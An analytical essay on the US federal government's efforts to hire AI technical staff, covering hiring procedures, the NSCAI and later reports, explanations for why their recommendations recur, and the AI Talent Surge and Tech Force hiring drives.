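# Building AI technical talent in the US government

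## What government technical capacity is, and how federal hiring works

A government's technical capacity consists of employees who can build, buy, test or judge artificial intelligence systems, and the tools and standing they need. The US federal government has roughly two million civilian employees, and only a small share of them have these skills. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, warned of a talent deficit in defence and intelligence. Since then, a series of reports has urged the government to hire more technical staff.

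Part of the argument for hiring technical staff concerns the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions of AGI differ, and forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. Some advocates therefore describe hiring technical staff as a no-regret option, meaning that it would leave the government no worse off than doing nothing in any of the futures they consider.

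### Four jobs behind one phrase

"AI talent" can mean at least four jobs, and a person who is excellent at one of them may be little use at another.

The most common kind of technical work is using AI in public services. In a typical job, a data scientist at a benefits agency fits a model to the agency's records and checks where it goes wrong. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, the White House group behind the hiring drive of 2023–2024, describes new staff working on the reliability of the electricity grid and on faster permits. An agency without such staff either goes without the technology or uses a tool that none of its employees can check, leaving the public to find the errors.

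Buying AI takes different skills, and the typical role is a programme manager with an engineering background who works with the contracting officer and can tell whether a bidder's claims are plausible. Contracting staff seldom have that knowledge, and their jobs do not usually require it. Without someone who has it, the agency has to take the vendor's word. Contractors built HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, which failed at its launch in October 2013. The government had to bring in outside engineers to help repair it.

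Technical staff also test and regulate what companies make. A research scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models (the most capable current AI systems), might spend weeks measuring how much a new model helps hackers. If nobody in government can do this, officials who write AI rules must rely on what developers choose to report about their own products.

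The last job needs the fewest people. Suppose an AI system has broken into a power company's network and the president has one afternoon to respond. Someone has to explain what the system can do next and which proposed responses would work. A technical adviser on the National Security Council staff could do this if they already had a security clearance and the trust of the people in the room. Otherwise, the company that built the system would have to explain, and nobody in the room could tell whether the explanation was right.

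Official counts of AI hires combine technical and non-technical roles. The Task Force counted hires into "AI and AI-enabling roles", which include software engineers and data scientists but also lawyers, privacy specialists and technical recruiters. Agencies may well need these people, but the total doesn't show whether any of them can test a model. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring and pay rules, reviewed 24 agencies in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). According to OPM's *Artificial Intelligence*, six included AI in their workforce planning, ten were working on it, and most were still trying to identify the AI specialists already on their staff.

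### The alternative: contractors and AI companies

An agency can pay a contractor or an AI company to supply these people instead of employing them itself, and the government already does this for much of its technology work.

The case for contracting out technical work is strong. An agency that already has a suitable contract can place an order under it and get engineers without posting a vacancy or ranking candidates. The company pays market salaries, which the government cannot do, as the AI and Tech Talent Task Force acknowledged for technical roles. The agency stops paying when the project ends, whereas a permanent employee stays on the payroll even if the skills they were hired for are out of date. Many of the people who know most about frontier models also work for the companies that train them, where they have computing equipment that few agencies could match.

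It is doubtful that contractors also save money. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told lawmakers that some contractors are "basically full-time employees in disguise" who earn 25% to 100% more than a federal employee would, according to FedManager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*. Kupor was defending a policy of having agencies treat contractors and staff as one budget and move money towards staff, and his range is too wide to show much about any particular job. OPM has since pushed in the same direction for technologists, telling agencies in 2026 guidance on staffing plans to reserve posts and money for AI, data science and software engineering.

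A more serious objection is that agencies that rely solely on contractors for digital expertise will come to understand the technology too poorly to buy it well without a contractor's advice. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Technical Talent in Government* makes this argument against the view that government should manage projects and data and outsource all development. It offers reasoning but no measurements. The argument also applies only to agencies that keep no expertise at all, which leaves plenty of room for contracting.

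How much the government can rely on outside specialists depends on the job. A contractor can build a claims-processing model well if someone inside the agency can check the result. Choosing between bidders is harder to outsource, and federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" work, such as awarding contracts and deciding policy, for officials. An AI company has a conflict of interest when it grades its own model or advises the president on an accident its system caused, however honest its staff are. An independent testing firm could do some of the grading, but an official would still have to know whether the tests were any good. The practical dispute is therefore over how many specialists the government needs on staff to use outside ones sensibly.

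### An ordinary hire, from vacancy to first day

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the standard procedure an agency would follow to hire a permanent data scientist. The work begins well before the job is advertised. Staff write or confirm a job analysis, which lists the tasks in the post and the skills they require. Under an executive order of October 2025, a strategic hiring committee in the agency must approve the vacancy. The agency must also classify the post by giving it an official occupation and a pay grade.

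OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* gives a manager one day to confirm the need for a hire and one day to file the request. But the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a Washington think tank that mapped the process, found that an out-of-date position description can add weeks or months, and that no public data exist on how long classification takes. Descriptions of AI jobs are presumably prone to going out of date, because the work changes faster than the paperwork. Late budgets also cause delay, because agencies hesitate to hire when they do not know how much they will have to spend. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2022, the government ran on 47 stopgap spending laws, which lasted up to 176 days each.

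The agency then posts a notice on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website, stating the duties, the grade, the starting pay and how it will rate applicants. Since 2025 the government has required four essay questions in notices for all but the lowest grades. One is about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

When the notice closes, human-resources staff remove applicants who are ineligible (most jobs require US citizenship) or who lack the minimum qualifications, and they score the rest. For years the score usually came from a questionnaire on which applicants rated themselves, often from one to five. The Federation of American Scientists reported that for 90% of competitive notices open to the public, agencies relied only on that questionnaire and a résumé review by human-resources staff. This is a poor way to pick a data scientist, because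 a confident beginner can outscore a careful expert and a reviewer with no technical training may not notice.

The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 ordered agencies to move towards real tests of skill. In May 2025 the administration went further and told agencies to stop ranking applicants by their self-assessments and to use at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) sets a target of using such assessments for 75% of positions in fiscal 2026 and all positions in fiscal 2027, up from about 20% in fiscal 2024.

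Under the "rule of many", the agency sets a passing score and sends the hiring manager a list of the candidates who met it, called the certificate. At this stage, veterans' preference adds five or ten points to the passing scores of eligible veterans, with ten going mainly to those with a service-related disability. A manager who wants to pass over a veteran for a non-veteran lower on the list needs a justification and formal approval. The manager then interviews candidates and chooses. In fiscal 2024, 88% of managers picked someone from the certificate, and of those who did not, 39% were dissatisfied with every name on it.

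The chosen candidate gets a tentative offer, a background check, an official offer, and then a start date. A Treasury Department service centre allots 10 days for the job notice to stay open, 15 for evaluating applications, 15 for interviews and selection, 10 for security and other checks, and 14 between the official offer and the first day. Jobs that involve classified material also require a clearance, which can take far longer.

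The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024. OPM was still using that figure as its baseline in March 2026, with a target of 80 days for both fiscal 2026 and 2027. The Federation of American Scientists divides the 101 days into 55 before the candidate accepts an offer and 46 between acceptance and the first day of work. Technical posts don't seem to be filled any faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took an average of 105.4 days to fill 45 information-technology management posts in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds*. GAO's inspector general warned that good candidates may accept other jobs while they wait.

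The average probably makes federal hiring look slightly faster than it is. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* covers 24 agencies and counts calendar days per completed hire, starting when a manager's confirmed need enters the system. It therefore leaves out candidates who gave up during the process and the months a manager may have spent securing funding for the post. OPM admitted in its *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) that it lacks complete and reliable hiring data for the whole government, which makes it hard to know whether the changes of 2025 have shortened the wait. In August 2026, OPM repeated the 80-day goal and urged agencies to use AI in hiring to help reach it, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

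### Grades, appointments and probation

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay table with 15 grades (GS-1 to GS-15) and ten steps in each. Each job has a set grade, and a person must qualify for it. New graduates often start at GS-5 or GS-7 and people with doctorates at GS-11, while senior specialists are usually at GS-13 to GS-15. Employees move up the steps mainly by serving long enough with acceptable performance. A local supplement raises pay in expensive cities, but the law caps the total at a little below $200,000 a year, so several of the highest steps in those cities pay the same.

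The table suits people whose careers advance steadily, but works poorly for a gifted 25-year-old engineer without a degree. The NSCAI noted how hard it was to hire such people at a grade that matched their expertise. Until recently, employees also generally had to spend a year at one grade before promotion to the next. OPM abolished that restriction in October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM issues new strategic plan for hiring at federal agencies* (2026).

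The data scientist in the example joined the competitive service, which had about 1.2 million members in September 2024, more than half the federal workforce. Its rules go back to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which Congress passed to replace patronage with open competition on merit. Much of the slowness described above comes from the steps meant to keep that competition fair. Agencies can avoid some of those steps by using direct hire authority, which lets them fill a competitive-service post without rating and ranking the candidates. They can also use the excepted service, which covers posts that Congress, the president or OPM has exempted from the standard competition. During the 2023–2024 drive, OPM let agencies use it to hire temporary AI staff for up to four years. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 26% of managers were unaware of the hiring flexibilities open to them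 in fiscal 2024.

A term appointment has a fixed end date. OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year stints, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Permanent employees start with a trial period, normally one year in the competitive service and up to two in the excepted service, during which they have few of their colleagues' protections against dismissal. Under an executive order of April 2025, the agency must certify before the end of this period that keeping them serves the public interest, or their employment ends. Specialists hired in a recruitment drive are therefore unusually easy to remove for their first year or two.

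### The technology offices

Several small offices have tried to bring technologists into government more quickly. The White House set up the US Digital Service in 2014, after the HealthCare.gov failure, to recruit senior engineers and designers to repair important public services. It had over 200 staff in April 2024. 18F was a consultancy inside the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency. Its staff built software for other agencies and helped them buy it until the administration closed 18F in 2025. The General Services Administration also housed the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which placed experienced technologists in agencies as senior advisers for a year, and the US Digital Corps, which took people early in their careers for two years, with a permanent federal job at the end. CAISI, the testing office, began as the US AI Safety Institute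 and by October 2026 had been renamed again, to CAISSI.

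## What the reports since 2021 ask for, and why they keep asking

The best-known plan for building technical capacity is in chapter 6 of the final report that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent to Congress in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chairman. The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready by 2025", meaning that both would reach a baseline level of readiness to use the technology. It saw a shortage of technical people as the greatest obstacle.

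In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the government's "human deficit" in AI talent was the greatest obstacle to buying, building and using AI for national security. They warned against creating a few posts for Silicon Valley technologists and stopping there.

### The NSCAI's diagnosis

The chapter's summary gives one pair of numbers for the shortage. In 2020 the United States had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs, and its universities produced only 71,000 computer science graduates a year. The figures came from Code.org, a charity that promotes computer science teaching, and they are a poor measure of the shortage. They compare the total number of open jobs with a single year's graduates, and they leave out experienced people who change jobs or who learned to program some other way. They also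 cover the whole economy, so they can't be used to work out how many specialists the Pentagon had in 2021 or how many it needed.

The commission's most debatable claim is that the biggest obstacle to recruiting specialists is the belief, often correct, that technical people in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. It accepted that the government also pays less than companies do and hires slowly, but thought these mattered less. If the commission was right, raising pay alone would help less than expected, because an engineer who took the job for the money would still lack the software and data to do it.

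The evidence for this ranking is thin. The commission cited its staff's discussions in May 2019 with the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of software engineers, and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board had interviewed more than fifty current and former members of the armed forces, and set out its own evidence in October 2019 in the Department of Defense's *Workforce Now*. Several interviewees described how the military had paid for specialised graduate degrees at prestigious universities and then repeatedly posted the graduates to unrelated jobs. An Army captain who was leaving told the board, "I would have stayed a Captain forever to do good work." The board admitted that its evidence of an exodus was anecdotal and that the armed services didn't appear to collect reliable data on the matter.

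These interviews are decent evidence about why technical people leave the military but much weaker evidence about recruiting, because everyone the board interviewed had already joined. A programmer who turned the government down over salary would not have been among them. The board itself quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, asking how he could persuade anyone to accept a pay cut of 50 to 75 percent.

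Later evidence supports the complaint about tools. In 2024 the AI and Tech Talent Task Force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies. About half said they lacked the datasets, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI, and about half knew of no clear process for requesting them. The Task Force did not ask whether bad tools or low pay mattered more, so the commission's ranking of the two is still a judgement by people who talked to insiders.

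### Organize, recruit, build, employ

The commission arranged its remedies under those four verbs, starting with "organize" because it believed departments had no suitable system for managing technical people. It proposed that each department create a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps. The Army manages doctors under separate rules for promotion and training because its ordinary career system doesn't suit them. A Digital Corps would manage programmers and data scientists separately too. It would recruit them, place them in posts, move them out again and set the standards they had to meet.

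Under "recruit", the commission wanted departments to open specialist recruiting offices, speed up hiring and security clearances, and make more use of temporary exchanges with outside institutions. It also wanted a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government for at least 38 days a year. The commission said these part-timers could not replace full-time staff, but they might teach, advise on a project or help to buy software.

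"Build" meant training people. The commission believed that AI specialists were too scarce for recruiting to end the government's shortage, so it proposed a US Digital Service Academy, a university that would train technical civil servants much as the military academies train officers. "Employ" concerned people the government had already hired. The government would create civilian occupations in software engineering, data science and AI so that specialists could spend a whole career in their field, and it would give them the tools and data they expected.

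This last group of proposals most directly addresses the problem the commission diagnosed. Work told Federal News Network in March 2021 that Congress was more interested in the academy. That is a pity if the commission was right about tools, because graduates of a new academy would have to work with the same bad equipment as everybody else.

All of this rests on the commission's case against outsourcing all development, and defence officials had been making a similar case for years. The commission cites a 2015 article by William LaPlante, "Owning the Technical Baseline", from a Pentagon journal on buying weapons.

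### Earlier versions of the advice

Much of the plan was familiar by 2021. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, wrote *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (2018) with two former heads of recruitment at the US Digital Service. It set out lessons from three federal technology teams that had hired more than 600 people. The Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2017 that the Pentagon create career paths for digital specialists. Two years later, it found that the Pentagon had taken "only modest steps" outside cybersecurity. The board thought there was by then a robust consensus on the need for such people, but no agreement on how to get them.

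There have been many proposals for improving the defence workforce. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) surveyed earlier and current ones and chose 24 for detailed analysis of their effectiveness, risk and cost.

Several more reports appeared in 2020. That March, the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, which Congress had created to review the military draft and other forms of national service, published *Inspired to Serve* (2020). The report is mostly about subjects other than technology, but it proposes overhauling federal hiring, creating a civilian cybersecurity reserve, and training future civil servants at universities the way the military trains reserve officers.

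The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its own first list, *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), in the same month. It has well over a dozen staffing proposals, including quicker security clearances for AI practitioners, more fellowships with industry, and a larger CyberCorps, the federal programme that pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for government service. The commission added the academy to its proposals in July 2020, according to AIwire's *U.S. AI Corps Seeks to Keep Pace with China* (2020). Schmidt told Federal News Network that the government needed people who could build, manage, contract for and design the technology.

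In December the Federation of American Scientists (2020) published a proposal for a different Digital Corps, for early-career technologists. The proposal drew on the Civic Digital Fellowship, a summer internship that had placed more than 200 young technologists at eleven federal agencies in less than five years. Over 34% of the 2020 group stayed at their agencies afterwards, full-time or part-time. The Biden administration launched the US Digital Corps soon after taking office, so some of this advice reached people who could act on it.

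### Who asks for what

After 2021, presidents and officials began to act on some of the advice as well as repeat it. President Biden launched the AI Talent Surge through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the Task Force made ten recommendations for extending it in April 2024. In June 2026, under a Republican president, a commission of business and policy figures made more proposals in *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

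In related work on AGI, Jim Mitre, who directs research on global risks at RAND, a US research organisation, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists the problems as a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, non-experts who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act beyond human control, and instability while countries race to build AGI. Mitre urged the government to plan for AGI even though its arrival was uncertain, and offered the five problems as a checklist for the next National Defense Strategy.

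The table compares six sets of proposals. "Argues" means that the authors gave reasons for a proposal, and "lists" that they only named it.

| Authors and date | More or easier hiring | Special pay | Academy or scholarships | Clearance reform | Exchange with industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, March 2020 (summary) | Lists easier hiring rules and more internships | Only indirectly, through a larger Cyber Excepted Service, a Pentagon personnel system with its own pay rules | Lists a larger CyberCorps | Lists faster reviews for AI practitioners | Lists more fellowships and partnerships |
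| National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, March 2020 (executive summary) | Argues for reform of all federal hiring | Only indirectly, through wider special personnel systems for health and cyber staff | Argues for a Public Service Corps at existing universities | None | For the military only |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, March 2021 (summary of chapter 6) | Argues for Digital Corps, recruiting offices and faster hiring | None; argues that pay is not the biggest obstacle | Argues for a Digital Service Academy | Argues that slow clearances hinder every other reform | Argues for a part-time reserve; lists temporary exchanges |
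| AI and Tech Talent Task Force, April 2024 (ten recommendations) | Argues for more money and more recruiters | Argues for higher limits on special pay | Argues for an AI scholarship, if funds allow | None | Lists rotations; argues for exchanges with universities, non-profits and local government |
| Mitre, March 2025 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Atlantic Council, June 2026 (chapter on talent) | Argues for job guarantees and mid-career posts in the Tech Force | None, though it names salary caps as a problem | Argues for an AI scholarship for graduate students | None | None |

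The comparison is incomplete. It leaves out, for example, the National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024 and the AI Action Plan of July 2025, both of which touch on staffing. It also consists mostly of reports written about the workforce, which one would expect to ask for staff.

Five of the six reports asked for more or easier hiring, and the same five asked for some route from education into government. They agreed less on other requests, so it seems an exaggeration to say that they all asked for the same five things. Only the Task Force argued directly for higher pay. Only the NSCAI asked for faster clearances, probably because it was writing about defence and intelligence, where many posts involve secret work, while the Task Force dealt mainly with civilian agencies.

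The reports' recommendations also differed in how forceful they were. The NSCAI told departments what they should create. The Task Force, which was writing to the president from inside his administration, often suggested that he or Congress "can consider" a change. It hoped that the National Science Foundation would set up an AI scholarship "pending the availability of funds".

Some of the 2026 requests fall outside the five categories. The Atlantic Council wanted all contracting officials who work on AI purchases to earn a standard AI certificate. It also wanted the White House science office to publish an annual count of AI talent, including gaps in the federal government. It called the workforce policies behind the AI Action Plan "relatively weak", though it was referring to the country's whole workforce.

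Mitre's row is empty because he made hardly any recommendations. He described dangers and urged that they be taken seriously, so his testimony shouldn't be counted as support for hiring or opposition to it. AGI specialists have also discussed how to respond to the dangers. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting at which two members of Congress and experts from RAND and elsewhere considered "no-regrets" actions that the government could take to prepare for the misuse, spread or loss of control of advanced AI.

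### Why the same advice keeps coming back

The simplest explanation is that the government never got the people it needed. If so, each new report should find a shortage, and the requests should fade once agencies fill their posts. Shortages do turn up every time. The Defense Innovation Board found one in 2019. Mignon Clyburn, an NSCAI commissioner, said in 2021 that the consistent message from talks with hundreds of officials was that the government lacked digital talent, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. In 2024 civilian agencies told the Task Force that they planned to hire over 500 more people for AI roles by September 2025 and needed over 350 more to meet current needs. More than half of the employees in the Task Force's survey thought their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI.

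This explanation is hard to assess because nobody has settled how many specialists would be enough. Agencies gave the Task Force their own figures in a year when most of the agencies OPM reviewed were still trying to identify the AI specialists they already employed, and without that count an agency doesn't know how many more it needs. AI also changed quickly, so an agency that had filled every post it wanted in 2021 might reasonably want different people by 2026. Without a target, agencies could report an unmet need at almost any level of staffing. The shortage is probably real, but the repeated requests are poor evidence of its size.

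Losing people it had already hired could explain why the government was still getting this advice in 2026, but not why it got the same advice every year from 2018 to 2021, before there had been a large AI hiring drive to undo. If losses were the cause, requests would follow them, and reports would start asking for job protection as well as recruitment. The Atlantic Council noted that the government recruited about 200 AI experts through the AI Talent Surge, and that many of them left in 2025 because of staff cuts led by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. It then asked for employment guarantees in the Tech Force to rebuild trust in federal careers. The NSCAI made no such request in its 2021 summary.

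Much other advice about AI also depends on having technical staff. The government needs them to test models, buy AI sensibly and respond to AI-enabled attacks, so commissions that recommend any of these eventually address staffing too. In its March 2020 recommendations, the NSCAI expected the government to struggle to make any significant progress on AI without better hiring, training and exchanges of talent. The Atlantic Council called a skilled federal workforce a "prerequisite" for governing and using the technology.

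In the RAND exercise behind *Infinite Potential*, for example, China had begun a crash programme to build AGI, and a US company was asking the government for support to do the same. The participants found that they had to judge the truth of the technical claims implied by the Chinese programme's timeline and of those the company made about itself.

Mitre similarly asked in his testimony what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could match a million of the best human programmers. He did not mention staff, but someone would have to find out whether the announcement was true before anyone could choose a response. If this explanation is right, staffing advice will keep appearing for as long as people give other advice about AI, whatever the government has already done about hiring. This accounts for the long run of requests better than the cuts do, but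 it doesn't explain why authors so often favour a particular remedy, such as scholarships.

Politics may help explain why reports keep asking for more technical talent, since the recommendation is cheap and offends few people. The six sums the Task Force cited from the president's 2025 budget request for AI staff, training and related work total at most $110 million, while the NSCAI wanted annual federal spending on non-defence AI research to rise to $32 billion. Members of both parties praised the talent proposals. At a House hearing on the NSCAI's report, the Democratic chairman, Jim Langevin, called it "foundational and enduring", and the senior Republican, Elise Stefanik, repeated its warning about the talent deficit, according to Federal News Network. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, also urged support for the NSCAI's plan. The Atlantic Council's commission had two Republicans and two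 Democrats from Congress as honorary co-chairs.

The proposals in the table are more often for scholarships and training than for changes that would take something away from an existing group. That is roughly what one would expect if authors were choosing easy advice, but there are exceptions. The National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service wanted veterans' preference to serve only as a tiebreaker between equally qualified candidates, which would take an advantage away from many veterans. It also warned that modernising the civil service was politically and technically difficult. The Atlantic Council called for more visas for foreign AI specialists, while acknowledging how divisive the subject had become. After the cuts of 2025, it is also hard to call hiring more federal employees uncontroversial.

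Technical talent is easy to endorse in general, but specific changes to pay, job security or veterans' rights have opponents. A politician can therefore praise a report without acting on its harder recommendations, and the next commission will find that they still haven't been adopted. Robert Work complained in 2021 that "conservative elements of the government" respond to bold proposals by asking to study them further.

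The last explanation, which has some truth to it, is that the same people keep writing the reports. In 2019 Schmidt chaired both the NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board, so when the commission's staff asked the board why specialists avoid government, they were consulting a body with the same chairman. After the NSCAI closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to carry on its work. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and in 2022 he became the head of RAND.

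The overlap continues in work on AGI. Mitre based his testimony on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Both men also helped edit the series that includes Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), as did Michael Horowitz, whose book on military innovation Mitre cited to the Senate. Mitre had worked at the Defense Department for over a decade before he joined RAND, according to his speaker biography on NSI's page for a talk he gave, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). None of this is improper, since few people know both AI and the Pentagon well and commissions naturally want the ones who do.

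A shared outlook could also come from shared employers. The NSCAI's members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. On the Atlantic Council's commission, 13 of the 19 ordinary members came from technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, and one of the two co-chairs came from Accenture Federal Services, a large government contractor. Both commissions recommended in-house expertise, and the Atlantic Council wanted officials who could hold vendors accountable, though companies that sell technology to the government might be expected to prefer a customer that relies on them. In-house expertise could still benefit vendors, because an agency with its own engineers may well buy more AI. The Atlantic Council asks readers not to attribute its conclusions to any individual commissioner or institution.

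The best evidence against the "same people" explanation is the national service commission of 2020. None of its 11 members sat on the NSCAI, and AI was a marginal subject for it. It visited 22 states, held 14 public hearings and read more than 4,300 public comments. It still concluded that federal hiring blocks younger people and those with critical skills, and it proposed a reserve corps and a new training route. The NSCAI's list of the same month included neither a reserve corps nor an academy, so the service commission was not repeating the NSCAI on those two points.

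These explanations are compatible, and at least three seem partly right. The subject probably keeps coming up mainly because other advice depends on having technical staff. Political convenience helps explain which versions of the advice are popular, and the losses of 2025 explain the new concern with job security. The small circle of authors matters more for judging how seriously to take their agreement.

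### Whether agreement among the reports is evidence

When six reports make the same recommendation, how strongly their agreement supports it depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose a commission is twice as likely to ask for more specialists if there is a serious shortage as it is if there isn't. If six commissions each investigated for themselves, their agreement would multiply the odds of a shortage by 2⁶, or 64. If five of them merely repeated the first, the odds would only double. If every commission would ask for specialists regardless of the facts, because the advice is safe and sounds sensible, any number of reports would leave the odds unchanged.

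The reports are only partly independent of one another. The Defense Innovation Board supported its claim of a consensus by citing national security strategies, Pentagon plans, and papers from two think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. The NSCAI then relied on the board for its claim about meaningful work, so their findings on that point rest largely on the same set of conversations. The Atlantic Council endorsed the NSCAI's target for research spending, calling it "commonly cited", so it had clearly read the NSCAI's report, but its case for federal staff also draws on the events of 2025.

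Schmidt described the NSCAI's report as a distillation of the views of "hundreds and hundreds of experts", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*. That is better than the views of 15 commissioners alone. But many of the people consulted for these reports were officials, and officials who want bigger technical teams have an obvious reason to say their teams are too small. The agencies that supplied the Task Force's figures have the same incentive. Interviewing more people like these would not remove the bias.

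The reports' agreement is most convincing on federal hiring. Commissions with different members, subjects and methods all found the system slow and badly suited to people with unusual skills, and OPM's own figures on hiring times support them. The agreement is less convincing on how many AI specialists the government needs, because the reports have no common way of measuring this.

The reports overlap, but they disagree on some remedies. The NSCAI ranked pay below meaningful work, while the Task Force asked Congress to raise the limits on pay. Only the NSCAI wanted a new academy; the others that proposed a training route preferred scholarships or a corps at existing universities. José-Marie Griffiths, an NSCAI commissioner and university president, told Federal News Network that the commission had also considered a network of existing universities, but decided that it would duplicate CyberCorps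 and that a single institution would be better at creating a culture of leadership.

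## Hiring many specialists quickly

In a hiring surge, the federal government recruits one kind of worker centrally, drops or shares some of the usual hiring steps, and tries to fill hundreds of posts within a year or two. It has tried this twice for AI and software specialists, with the AI Talent Surge, which began in October 2023, and the Tech Force, which began in December 2025.

### What a surge changes in the procedure

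The best-known shortcut is direct hire authority. OPM grants it when agencies have a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates, according to Federal News Network's *New direct hire authority aims to assist agencies with AI talent surge*. In late December 2023, OPM granted it for AI posts in six occupations, including data scientist and management analyst. An agency using it skips rating and ranking applicants, but still has to classify the job, advertise it and check that applicants are qualified. Because applicants aren't scored, veterans don't receive preference points.

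Direct hire probably saves only a modest amount of time. It mainly shortens the evaluation of applications, for which the Treasury service centre's timetable allows 15 days. An out-of-date job description, a late budget or the background check delays a direct hire as much as any other. Nearly half of the average wait comes after the candidate accepts the offer, when ranking no longer matters.

Agencies also used the authority in only about 30% of their announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs after the surge began, according to an April 2024 report from the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. This figure slightly understates the authority's appeal, because agencies didn't have it for the first two months of the surge.

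OPM also let agencies change the qualifications they required for the temporary excepted-service appointments of up to four years. *Smarter IT Delivery Schedule A Hiring Authority* (Archuleta, 2015), a memo by OPM's then director, had authorised similar excepted appointments for digital-service staff. The Tech Force uses a version meant for fellowships. Under the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a fellow gets up to two years, which the department can extend to four, and has no right to another federal job afterwards. The rules don't require public notice of these posts, but OPM advertises them anyway and applies veterans' preference.

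A hiring surge also needs a quick way to assess unfamiliar applicants. In *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, a former White House budget official says the Defense Department once rejected a nationally recognised programmer, at least at first, because the résumé's wording didn't match OPM's keywords.

One remedy is a "subject matter expert qualification assessment", in which practitioners read every résumé. Candidates who pass go on to interviews, coding exercises or written tests run by other practitioners, while human-resources staff make sure the process follows the merit rules. This takes a lot of the experts' time, and the agency is already short of experts. The Tech Force saves some of that time by starting with a standard coding test from an outside company. Only candidates who pass it go on to the résumé review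 and interviews.

Such an assessment is more useful if several agencies can use the results. A 2016 law lets one agency screen applicants for a job and other agencies hire from the resulting list, known as a shared certificate, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. OPM and seven agencies used this method to hire roughly 5,000 people for the Biden administration's infrastructure programmes. The Agriculture Department filled 39 human-resources jobs from a single list.

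Other shared lists went to waste, according to the FAS essay. Some agencies didn't trust screening they hadn't run themselves, so they screened everyone again. Hiring managers often drafted a new job notice without knowing that a list for the same job already existed. Others asked for candidates but moved so slowly that names expired from the list before anyone made an offer.

Central recruiting is the most visible part of a surge. The Biden administration set up a single web page for AI jobs, started training recruiters and supported job fairs. At one fair in autumn 2023, 32 agencies advertised about 100 technology jobs to 4,500 people and hired over 100 people as a result. The October 2024 fair had a waiting list of about 3,400, according to OPM (2024).

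### The AI Talent Surge

The Task Force counted the people hired in the first five months after President Biden's executive order and grouped them by hiring route. It also reported what each programme planned to do next.

| Route | Hired, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | To be decided |
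| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | To be decided |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | To be decided |
| Agencies' own hiring | 150+ | No figure | 500+ |
| Total | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

Agencies did most of the hiring themselves. More than 15 hired at least one person, and they still reported needing over 350 people beyond these plans.

The White House counted over 200 hires by late July 2024, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In November, OPM put the total at over 250. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) dates that figure to October.

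Taken at face value, these counts mean that hiring slowed sharply, from 172 people in five months to about 80 in the next seven. The three technology programmes alone had planned to bring in 72 people by the end of August. Either the programmes fell well short of that, or agencies hired almost nobody outside them. Officials may also have changed what they were counting. The Task Force counted people in "AI and AI-enabling roles", while OPM counted "AI Practitioners", which sounds narrower. All the totals are minimums, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

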